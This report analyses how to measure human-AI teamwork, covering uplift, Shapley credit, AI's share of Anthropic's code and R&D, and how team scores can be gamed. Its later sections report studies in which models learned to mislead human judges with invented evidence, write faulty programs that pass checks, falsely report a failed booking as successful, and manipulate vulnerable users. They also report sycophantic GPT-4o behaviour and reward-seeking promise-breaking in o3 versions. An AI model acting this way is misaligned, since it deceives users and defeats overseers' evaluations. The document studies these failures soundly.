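METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the rate without that contribution would be about 1.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But the 80% is a judgment, because there is no comparable company working without AI to serve as a control for Anthropic.

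Outsiders can't fully check that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted material, but it reported that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The access still mattered, since including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

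The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is the plausible cause, as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. An estimate of 1.4 would not support that conclusion.

Counting code would have given a much larger number. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did 8 times as much research. He argues that it probably implies researchers were more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree.

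Human attention seems to be scarce at Anthropic too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. It also found that individual employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Because the study followed the same people over time, the increase can't be explained by better workers adopting the tools first, but other changes at the company over the same months may have contributed.

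### Comparing the effects with those from trials

The table converts time savings from METR's trials with programmers into tasks per hour to make them easier to compare with the records from firms. For example, an 18% time saving allows 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as many tasks per hour.

| Evidence | What it counts | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial, early 2025 | Tasks per hour | −16% |
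| METR's second trial, returning programmers | Tasks per hour | +22%, could be chance |
| Chen and Stratton, agents | Lines of code | +30% |
| Chen and Stratton, agents | Finished issues | At most about +12% |
| METR on Anthropic | Pace of model improvement | About +100% |

The coding gains at firms are close to the result of the second trial, although the two methods err in different ways. The trial's estimate is probably too low because some developers refused to work without AI. Chen and Stratton measured the effect of a firm adopting AI, so their averages include engineers who never used it. If half the engineers used agents and the rest were unaffected, a 30% gain for the firm would mean a 60% gain for those who used them.

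The figure for Anthropic is much larger partly because its staff use newer models, including unreleased ones, for many parts of their work. The figure also comes from a single company that helps develop the tools it uses, so other employers shouldn't expect the same gain.

A company that plans to give all its staff a new AI tool could get better evidence by randomly choosing which teams get it first. The teams still waiting would serve as the control group, and the company could measure how much work each team finishes, counting the time spent on review. Staff would have less reason to refuse than in METR's trial, because those without the tool would get it within a few months.

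## Dividing the credit between person and AI

Team scores measure what a person and an AI achieve together. An employer, a journal editor or a court may also want to know whose work it was. That could mean who caused the result, who produced the output, or who is responsible for it.

Suppose a programmer asks an AI to fix a fault in a shop's website. The AI writes 200 lines of code, and she deletes one that would have erased customers' orders. The AI produced nearly all the output, but the repair was safe to use only because of her deletion. If she approved the code as part of her job, she or her employer is responsible for all of it, including the 199 lines she left unchanged.

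A test score can't determine who is responsible for a decision, because laws, contracts and professional rules do that. If software writes 90% of a report and a doctor signs the diagnosis, the doctor's responsibility doesn't fall to 10%. An evaluation can still provide relevant facts, such as whether the doctor had enough time to check the report.

### Why causal credit has no single answer

The simplest way to measure a contribution is to remove the contributor and see how the score changes. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests reporting both how much the AI improves the person's result and how much the person improves the AI's. In the 40/90/80 case, these figures are +40 and −10, which add up to 30, although the team scored 80. In other cases the sum is too large. If a person and an AI each score zero alone and 100 together, removing either one loses all 100 points, so each would get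 full credit.

Credit would be easy to divide if the solo scores added up to the team score. In the 40/90/80 case, they add up to 130, 50 points more than the team score. Some of the excess may arise because the person and the AI can answer the same questions, and some because they get in each other's way. The excess exists only when they work together, so an experiment can measure it but can't show how much of it to assign to each.

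The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides this excess evenly. Each member's credit is the change in score when they join the team, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of joining | Person adds | AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person first | 40 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| AI first | 80 − 90 = −10 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 65 |

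In general:

Person's credit = ½[H + (T − A)]

AI's credit = ½[A + (T − H)]

The credits always add up to the team score. Shapley proved that no other rule does this while also treating interchangeable members equally, giving nothing to a member who never changes the score, and letting credits from separate tasks be summed. These conditions sound fair, but they require giving both orders equal weight. If the AI always writes a draft and the person then reviews it, someone could argue that only the AI-first order matters and the person's credit should be −10.

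The person's 15 points can also mislead a manager, because removing the person would raise the score by 10. The Shapley value credits the person for the 40 points they would have scored without the AI. That might be a reasonable way to share a bonus, but it is a poor way to decide who should do the work.

The table applies the formula to the skin disease study described earlier and to *CentaurEval*, with percentages rounded.

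| | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Person's credit | AI's credit | Effect of removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 40 | 90 | 80 | 15 | 65 | +10 |
| Doctors and skin disease | 71 | 88 | 83 | 33 | 50 | +5 |
| CentaurEval | 19 | 1 | 31 | 25 | 6 | −30 |

CentaurEval's participants get about four-fifths of the credit, largely because the researchers kept only tasks that the AI almost always failed. With different programming tasks, the AI could have received most of the credit.

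The split also depends on the baseline score. The formula gives a team with no members a score of zero, but random guessing on a test with four options per question scores 25% on average. If the 40/90/80 case were such a test, only 55 of the 80 points would be left to divide. The person would get 2.5 of them, so their share would fall from 19% to under 5%.

The evaluator also chooses how many members to count. The AI model and the software that connects it to the user could count as separate members, each useless without the other. Averaging over all six orders would then give the person 23.3 points instead of 15, even though the work was the same.

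### Estimating ability with and without AI

The Shapley value divides a group's average score but does not show which people contributed most. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann estimate each person's contribution with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They applied it to the 667 people in the ChatBench data.

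A simplified version of such a model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a right answer:

Log-odds alone = θ − b

Log-odds with AI = κ + a − b

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ is the same person's ability with AI, b is the difficulty of the question and a is the average effect of the AI. Suppose θ, κ and b are zero, so that the person has a 50% chance of answering correctly alone. An AI with a = 1 raises the chance to 73%. If κ were also 1, the chance would be 88%. The AI and the person's skill with it then contribute equally to the log-odds, but whichever the evaluator adds first appears to contribute 23 percentage points, and the other 15.

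Riedl and Weidmann found that people who did worse alone gained more from AI, and that the AI helped most on difficult questions. The percentage scale can produce part of such a pattern. An AI with a = 1 raises a 30% chance of success to 54%, but an 80% chance only to 92%.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, is the only human trait they report as predicting good teamwork. It varied from moment to moment in the same person, and the quality of the AI's replies varied with it. Fixed differences between people, such as education, can't explain that variation, but the difficulty of the question might if people write less considerate prompts when they are confused.

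In their 2025 results, the average gain is 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama, while the 2026 version gives 16 to 24. For people in ChatBench who could ask the AI straight away, the simple average of the uplift in its five subjects is about 20 points with GPT-4o and 8 with Llama. These figures cover different sets of participants and don't all adjust for difficulty, but they differ enough that evaluators should publish the unadjusted averages alongside any estimate from a statistical model.

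The division between κ and a also depends on who took part. Because a is an average, it includes whatever skill with AI the participants had in common. If they had all taken a good course on writing prompts first, their scores with AI would have risen together, and the improvement would have counted as the AI's.

### Varying how much the person does

An experimenter can learn more about the person's contribution by varying how much the person is allowed to do. CentaurEval compared four levels of human intervention, from none to a full partnership. The gap between the extremes shows that people mattered a great deal on these tasks, and the intermediate levels can help show which kind of human input mattered.

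Suppose an AI working alone scores 60. An experimenter randomly assigns people to answer the AI's questions about the task, review its plan, or do both.

| | No plan review | Plan review |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 60 | 70 |
| Answers | 72 | 75 |

Answering questions adds 12 points by itself but only 5 when someone also reviews the plan, perhaps because both reveal the same missing requirement. If an experiment tested only no help, answers, and answers with plan review, the review would appear to add just 3 points. Testing all four combinations shows that the review adds 10 points by itself. The company could then decide whether the 3 points gained by adding review to answers justify the reviewer's time.

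Each additional kind of help doubles the number of combinations, so three kinds need eight groups and four need 16. Restricting how people can help may also make them behave unnaturally. Someone who is allowed to answer questions but not to correct an obvious mistake could lose interest in the task.

The baseline without a person also has to be a fair comparison. UpBench had no group of AI agents that made a second attempt without the freelancers' comments. An experimenter could add one by giving some agents only a standard message, such as "check your work and try again".

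The same idea can help trace a single decision. CentaurEval concludes that strategic breakthroughs can come from either the person or the AI, but a transcript may not show which. In the tile-matching task, the AI proposed the fast method after the participant had steered it away from a slow one. An evaluator could return the AI to the point just before the participant's message, then run it 20 times with that message and 20 times with "try again" instead. If the AI found the fast method 14 times with the participant's message and twice with "try again", the message would have raised its success rate from 10% to 70%. An evaluator can't reset the participant this way, so it is much harder to test how much the AI's messages helped the person.

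### Counting text, decisions and information

Companies more often count output, because they can do so from existing records without running an experiment. Even a simple measure like the AI's share of the code depends on when they count. If an AI writes 1,000 lines, and a programmer deletes 600 of them and adds 100 of her own, the AI wrote 91% of all the lines written but 80% of the lines in the finished program. Neither figure measures what she contributed by choosing which lines to delete.

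Counting decisions gives more weight to this kind of judgment. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. According to an automatic classifier, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A person's overall share depends on the mix of the two. At these rates, a person would make 30% of the decisions in a session with 20 planning decisions and 80 execution decisions, and 45% in a session with 50 of each. A simple count also treats all decisions equally, though one may matter more than all the rest.

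In 2024 Yueqi Xie and colleagues proposed using information theory to measure how much of the information in a finished text came from the person's input. Their method compares the probability a language model assigns to the text with and without that input. It measures information in bits, where each additional bit means the text is half as probable. If a text has 200 bits of information without the person's instructions and 50 bits with them, the person supplied 150 of the 200 bits, or 75%, even if the AI wrote every word.

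Unlike a word count, this gives credit for detailed instructions, but it doesn't distinguish useful from useless information. An instruction to mention a purple giraffe in a legal contract would add many bits. A doctor who chooses correctly between two diagnoses to which the model assigns equal probability adds only one bit, even if the choice saves a life. Ashby's measure of intelligence had the same weakness when he applied it to a telephone directory.

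### Two figures from one company

Two figures that Anthropic published in 2026 show how much an AI's share of the credit depends on the measure. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026) reports that, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. A month earlier, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work.

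The 90% is a share of output, so it depends on which code the company includes. In mid-2026, the news site The Decoder reported that Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's production code, the code that runs its products and systems, but over 90% if the count included scripts and experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had argued in October 2025 that if Anthropic considered the share important, it should explain exactly how it measured the share and what code it included.

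Claude's share of the code can also rise without people writing any less. According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If engineers had written all their own code in 2024 and still wrote the same amount, Claude would account for 44/45 of the code, or about 98%.

The 26% is the share of work that Claude "leads". It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) and is based on ratings by the company's own models. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90% of the work involved "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close human direction. Since the two figures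 add up to more than 100%, the 90% presumably includes the 26%.

The rating scale reportedly comes from Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal for tracking the automation of AI research. O\*NET is a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Rating tasks this way includes work that produces no code, such as deciding which experiment to run, but raters must judge where collaboration ends and leading begins. Anthropic could check its models' ratings by asking the staff who did the work to rate a random sample of the same tasks.

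An AI can write most of the code in a set of projects and still lead only a minority of the work. Suppose a team finishes ten research projects of equal size, and Claude writes 90% of the code in each. If people directed Claude closely on seven projects and gave it only a general instruction on the other three, Claude wrote 90% of the code and led 30% of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledged that Claude was weaker at choosing goals, a weakness that would affect the share of work it leads much more than the share of code it writes.

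Other measures at the company give different answers again:

| Measure | Period in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions written by Claude | September | Over 90% |
| Research and development work led by Claude | August | 26% |
| Working hours of interactive AI agents compared with employees' | August | 6 to 1 |
| Acceleration in model improvement attributed to AI | October | About 80% |

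The ratio of working hours from Wilmers and colleagues implies that agents accounted for about 86% of the combined hours, but an agent and a person may produce very different amounts of work in an hour.

Only the last row, METR's estimate, is about causes. It divides the increase in the pace of progress, not all the work, so it doesn't mean AI did 80% of the research. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the increase came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

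*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends tracking several measures together, including how researchers spend their time, because each can offset weaknesses in the others. For example, if Claude's share of the code rose from 90% to 98% but researchers spent as many hours as before directing and correcting Claude, the increase would be weak evidence that the company needed researchers less.

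## What happens when AI is optimized for team scores

A developer can raise a team score by building an AI that helps people more, or by some other means. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when he wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. In AI evaluation, a Goodhart failure occurs when a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure because developers or models have optimized for it.

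*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure. The table gives an example of how each could occur with team scores.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck, so choosing the highest also selects for luck | A company tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best result |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not unusual ones | Users learn to accept every answer, which works until the AI meets harder cases |
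| Causal | Someone raises the measure without advancing the goal | An AI writes longer answers because users rate them higher |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A company sends unusually skilled users to the test |

The regressional kind is unavoidable because every measure contains some error. Suppose models' true uplift has a standard deviation of 4 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. A model that scores 10 points above average then has a true uplift only about 6.4 points above average (10 × 16/25). It is still probably a good choice, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how the errors are distributed. If huge errors are more common than huge improvements, a higher score among the top scorers can go with a worse result.

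Few developers have trained AI on team scores, so most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as training on users' approval.

### When the person only approves

Many teams in earlier experiments would have scored higher if the person had interfered less. In the 40/90/80 case, an AI that persuaded the person to accept all its answers would raise the team score to 90. Uplift would rise from +40 to +50 and synergy from −10 to zero, even though the person would contribute nothing.

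That is an improvement for someone who only wants right answers. But the person may also stop catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose a careful user corrects half of those mistakes but also changes 8% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

| | AI right on 90% of cases | AI right on 70% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts everything | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| User checks carefully | 87.8% | 79.4% |

A developer who optimized the team score on cases like those in the first column would favour anything that discouraged users from checking, such as a more confident tone. On the harder cases, those users would then score about 9 points lower than if they had kept checking.

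Nobody has shown that training AI on a team score has this effect, but people often defer to AI that wasn't trained this way, as some of the doctors in the skin disease study did. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, "Faster Completion, Less Learning", as part of growing evidence of "cognitive surrender" among students who let AI do their thinking.

An evaluator can look for this problem by including cases that the AI gets wrong, then reporting how many mistakes users catch and how many right answers they change to wrong ones. An AI that errs 2% of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so the evaluator may have to add more cases with mistakes. Users who notice the extra mistakes may check more carefully than they would at work.

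### When unaided skill declines

Uplift also rises if people get worse at working without AI. Suppose people score 60 alone and 75 with an AI. After a year of relying on it, they score 50 alone and 74 with it. Uplift has risen from 15 to 24, although they do worse both with and without the AI. The table compares this with a tool that teaches its users, assuming the AI alone scores 70 throughout.

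| | Person alone | Team | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 75 | +15 | +5 |
| After a year, skill declines | 50 | 74 | +24 | +4 |
| After a year, the tool teaches | 70 | 80 | +10 | +10 |

Uplift ranks the three situations in exactly the wrong order, while synergy ranks them correctly. Synergy does so only because it compares every team score with the same number, the AI's solo score. If the AI scored 40 alone, the person would be the stronger partner in every row, and synergy would equal uplift.

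Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a similar perverse incentive, the "cobra effect". In the story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. A company that earned money for each point of uplift would likewise benefit if its users became less capable on their own.

Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because people with weakened skills would end up in both groups. Human-parity benchmarks have the same weakness. An AI that scored 55 could go from losing to people to beating them without improving, because people's scores had fallen.

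*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. AI improved their results in the short term, but they then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without it, but scored 17% worse on a later test. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They solved 127% more practice problems than students without ChatGPT and did about as well as them on the test. In this case, a developer who looked only at the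 practice scores would still have chosen the hint version, which was less harmful.

AI help can also leave people's unaided skill unchanged. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants at the firm BCG, most of whom had no coding experience. Some received GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training with it, while the control group learned to use public resources such as the programming site Stack Overflow. Each person then attempted two 90-minute data science tasks.

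Consultants using GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. When they later answered technical questions without it, they did no better than the control group, so there was no sign that they had learned more or lost skill. They were also worse than the control group at predicting which problems ChatGPT could solve, which could make them worse at deciding when to check its answers.

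Evidence from everyday work is less clear. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in procedures without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards.

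The drop is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009), but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The heavier workload could have affected how well the doctors did.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

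| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. The result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one, because its 95% interval extends down to about 23%. AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may not have relied on it much.

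Unaided skill may even improve. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better than those who learned without it. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing people without the AI before and after a session. These tests could detect immediate learning, but not a gradual decline in unaided skill. To detect a decline, an evaluator could randomly give some people the AI for several months and then test everyone without it. Detecting a 5-point difference when scores have a standard deviation of 15 would take about 141 people per group. How much a decline matters depends on the work. In the example, people who always had the AI would lose only 1 point, but a doctor may need to catch the AI's mistakes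 or work when it is unavailable.

### When approval replaces accuracy

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training makes answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Optimizing a team score would work in much the same way if the score depended on user satisfaction.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this kind of optimization affects accuracy. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. For the questions, the researchers tried one reward based on general preferences and another based on judgments of similar answers.

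| Training | Change in approval | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but they became better at defending wrong answers, for example by choosing evidence selectively or inventing it. Scoring the team against an answer key would expose this, because the score would fall when people accepted more wrong answers. But an objective test can also be too narrow. The programming models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, and they learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people used to check them.

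In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. In one task, the user couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, it learned to identify them and behaved normally with almost everyone else.

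An average team score could easily hide such harm. If 2% of users each lost 50 points, the average would fall by only 1 point, and a trial with 100 participants would have a 13% chance of including none of these users. Adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Because the researchers designed the simulated users' feedback to be exploitable, the experiments show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be.

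A similar but milder problem occurred in a real product when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, so OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the reward that had limited flattery.

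Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block a release even when A/B tests looked good. Because OpenAI had made several changes at once, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

Models can also learn to aim for whatever they think an evaluator will reward. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models it studied too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately but warned that later ones might. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, before any safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version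 that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They taught a second copy the reverse.

The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend was weaker on some other tests, and these results don't describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

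A model trained on team scores might ask thoughtful questions and teach its partner during an evaluation only because it has learned to seek reward. Training it on more kinds of task might not fix this, because a helpful model and a score-seeking one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. Evaluators could check for the problem by comparing the model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use. Nobody has yet reported it in a model trained on team scores.

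### Choosing operators, tasks and submissions

A developer can also raise a team score without changing the model. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests that contestants could bring their own human partners, but a developer may then send its most skilled users. Suppose ordinary people score 70 with model P and 72 with model Q, but P's developer sends experts who score 85 with it. P will appear to be the better assistant. The evaluator can prevent this by recruiting all the participants and randomly assigning them to models.

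The choice of tasks can matter as much. *CentaurEval* openly kept tasks that AI alone almost always failed, but a company could quietly choose the tasks where its own assistant helped most. An independent evaluator should therefore choose the tasks before seeing any team's results.

Choosing among submissions is a documented form of gaming. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 model versions that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. To find out how much luck can affect a ranking, its researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

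Luck could matter even more in team trials, because people's scores vary widely. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial with two groups of 50 people measures uplift with a standard error of 3 points. If a company ran ten such trials on equally good versions of a model, the best result would be about 4.6 points too high on average, so a true uplift of 5 points would look like 9.6. At $600 per participant, the ten trials would cost $600,000, which would deter a small company but not a large one.

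*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every result and limiting how many versions a company can test privately at once, perhaps to three. For team trials, the evaluator could also retest the winner with new participants and report only the second result, so that luck with participants in the first trial wouldn't affect the published score.

### Exploiting a simulated user

Training usually takes far more conversations than human participants could supply, so developers who optimize for teamwork will probably use simulated users. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulated users' quirks. For example, Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers often gave their full details unprompted, so an assistant trained with them might not learn to ask for an order number.

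Suh and colleagues saw this kind of failure in the assistant they trained with a role-playing model. The problem isn't inevitable, since *CollabLLM* used simulated conversations to train an assistant that saved real people time.

Making the simulated user more realistic may not be enough. Wen and colleagues chose a programming reward that resembled human judgment. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. Training on this reward won more approval from real people but barely improved the programs. A realistic simulated user can train a model to exploit real human weaknesses, so developers also need to reward the right outcome.

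Testing with a different simulated user can reveal some of these problems, but others may not show up with any simulated user, so developers should also test the assistant with real people and check the results independently.

### Whether team scores are easier to game

Solo benchmarks have many of the same problems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how scores lose meaning when models train on test questions, or when developers report results selectively or tune models to please raters. All three could happen with team scores. For instance, a model that had memorized the answers could pass them on to its partner.

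Team tests have some protection against gaming, because running thousands of trials would be very expensive and new participants may notice useless advice that an automated grader would miss. But a developer has more ways to influence the result, including who takes part and how much practice they get. The AI can also make participants more trusting or less skilled.

The risk therefore depends on the scoring rule. If a team answers exam questions and an answer key determines the score, the main concerns are memorization and selective reporting, as with solo benchmarks. If users rate the help they received, the team score is probably easier to game, because the AI can influence the users who rate it.

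### How much the guards can do

No single guard covers all these problems.

| Guard | What it can reveal | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later tests without AI | Lost skill | Losses that take longer to appear |
| Objective outcomes | Convincing wrong answers | Anything the outcome leaves out |
| Hidden tasks | Memorized answers | Errors in the tasks themselves |
| Independent recruitment | Hand-picked users | Differences between participants and real users |
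| All solo and team scores | A falling baseline, or a person who adds nothing | Trials that the developer never published |

Objective outcomes are the most useful guard against an AI that seeks approval. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, checking whether the flight was booked would catch the lie, but a satisfaction survey would not. Some goals, however, have no simple outcome to check. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length, in which case a higher score doesn't show that people have become more capable. Expert judgment can help with such goals, as when OpenAI's testers noticed something its measurements had missed.

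Keeping tasks hidden protects against training on the test, which can raise scores substantially. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment in which raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues also want evaluators to publish records of people working with AI so that researchers can study them, which conflicts with keeping the tasks hidden. Evaluators could publish the records after retiring the tasks.

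Secrecy also requires outsiders to trust the evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators who hide some or all of their process. An outside auditor could inspect the hidden tasks and check that no developer had paid for early access.

An evaluator who has measured the person's solo score, the AI's solo score and the team score can report all three with little extra work. Readers could then see that uplift had risen from 15 to 24 because people had become worse alone. They still wouldn't know about trials that a company had chosen not to publish. A public register could help if companies had to list each trial before it began. If a company registered ten trials and published one, readers would know that nine results were missing.
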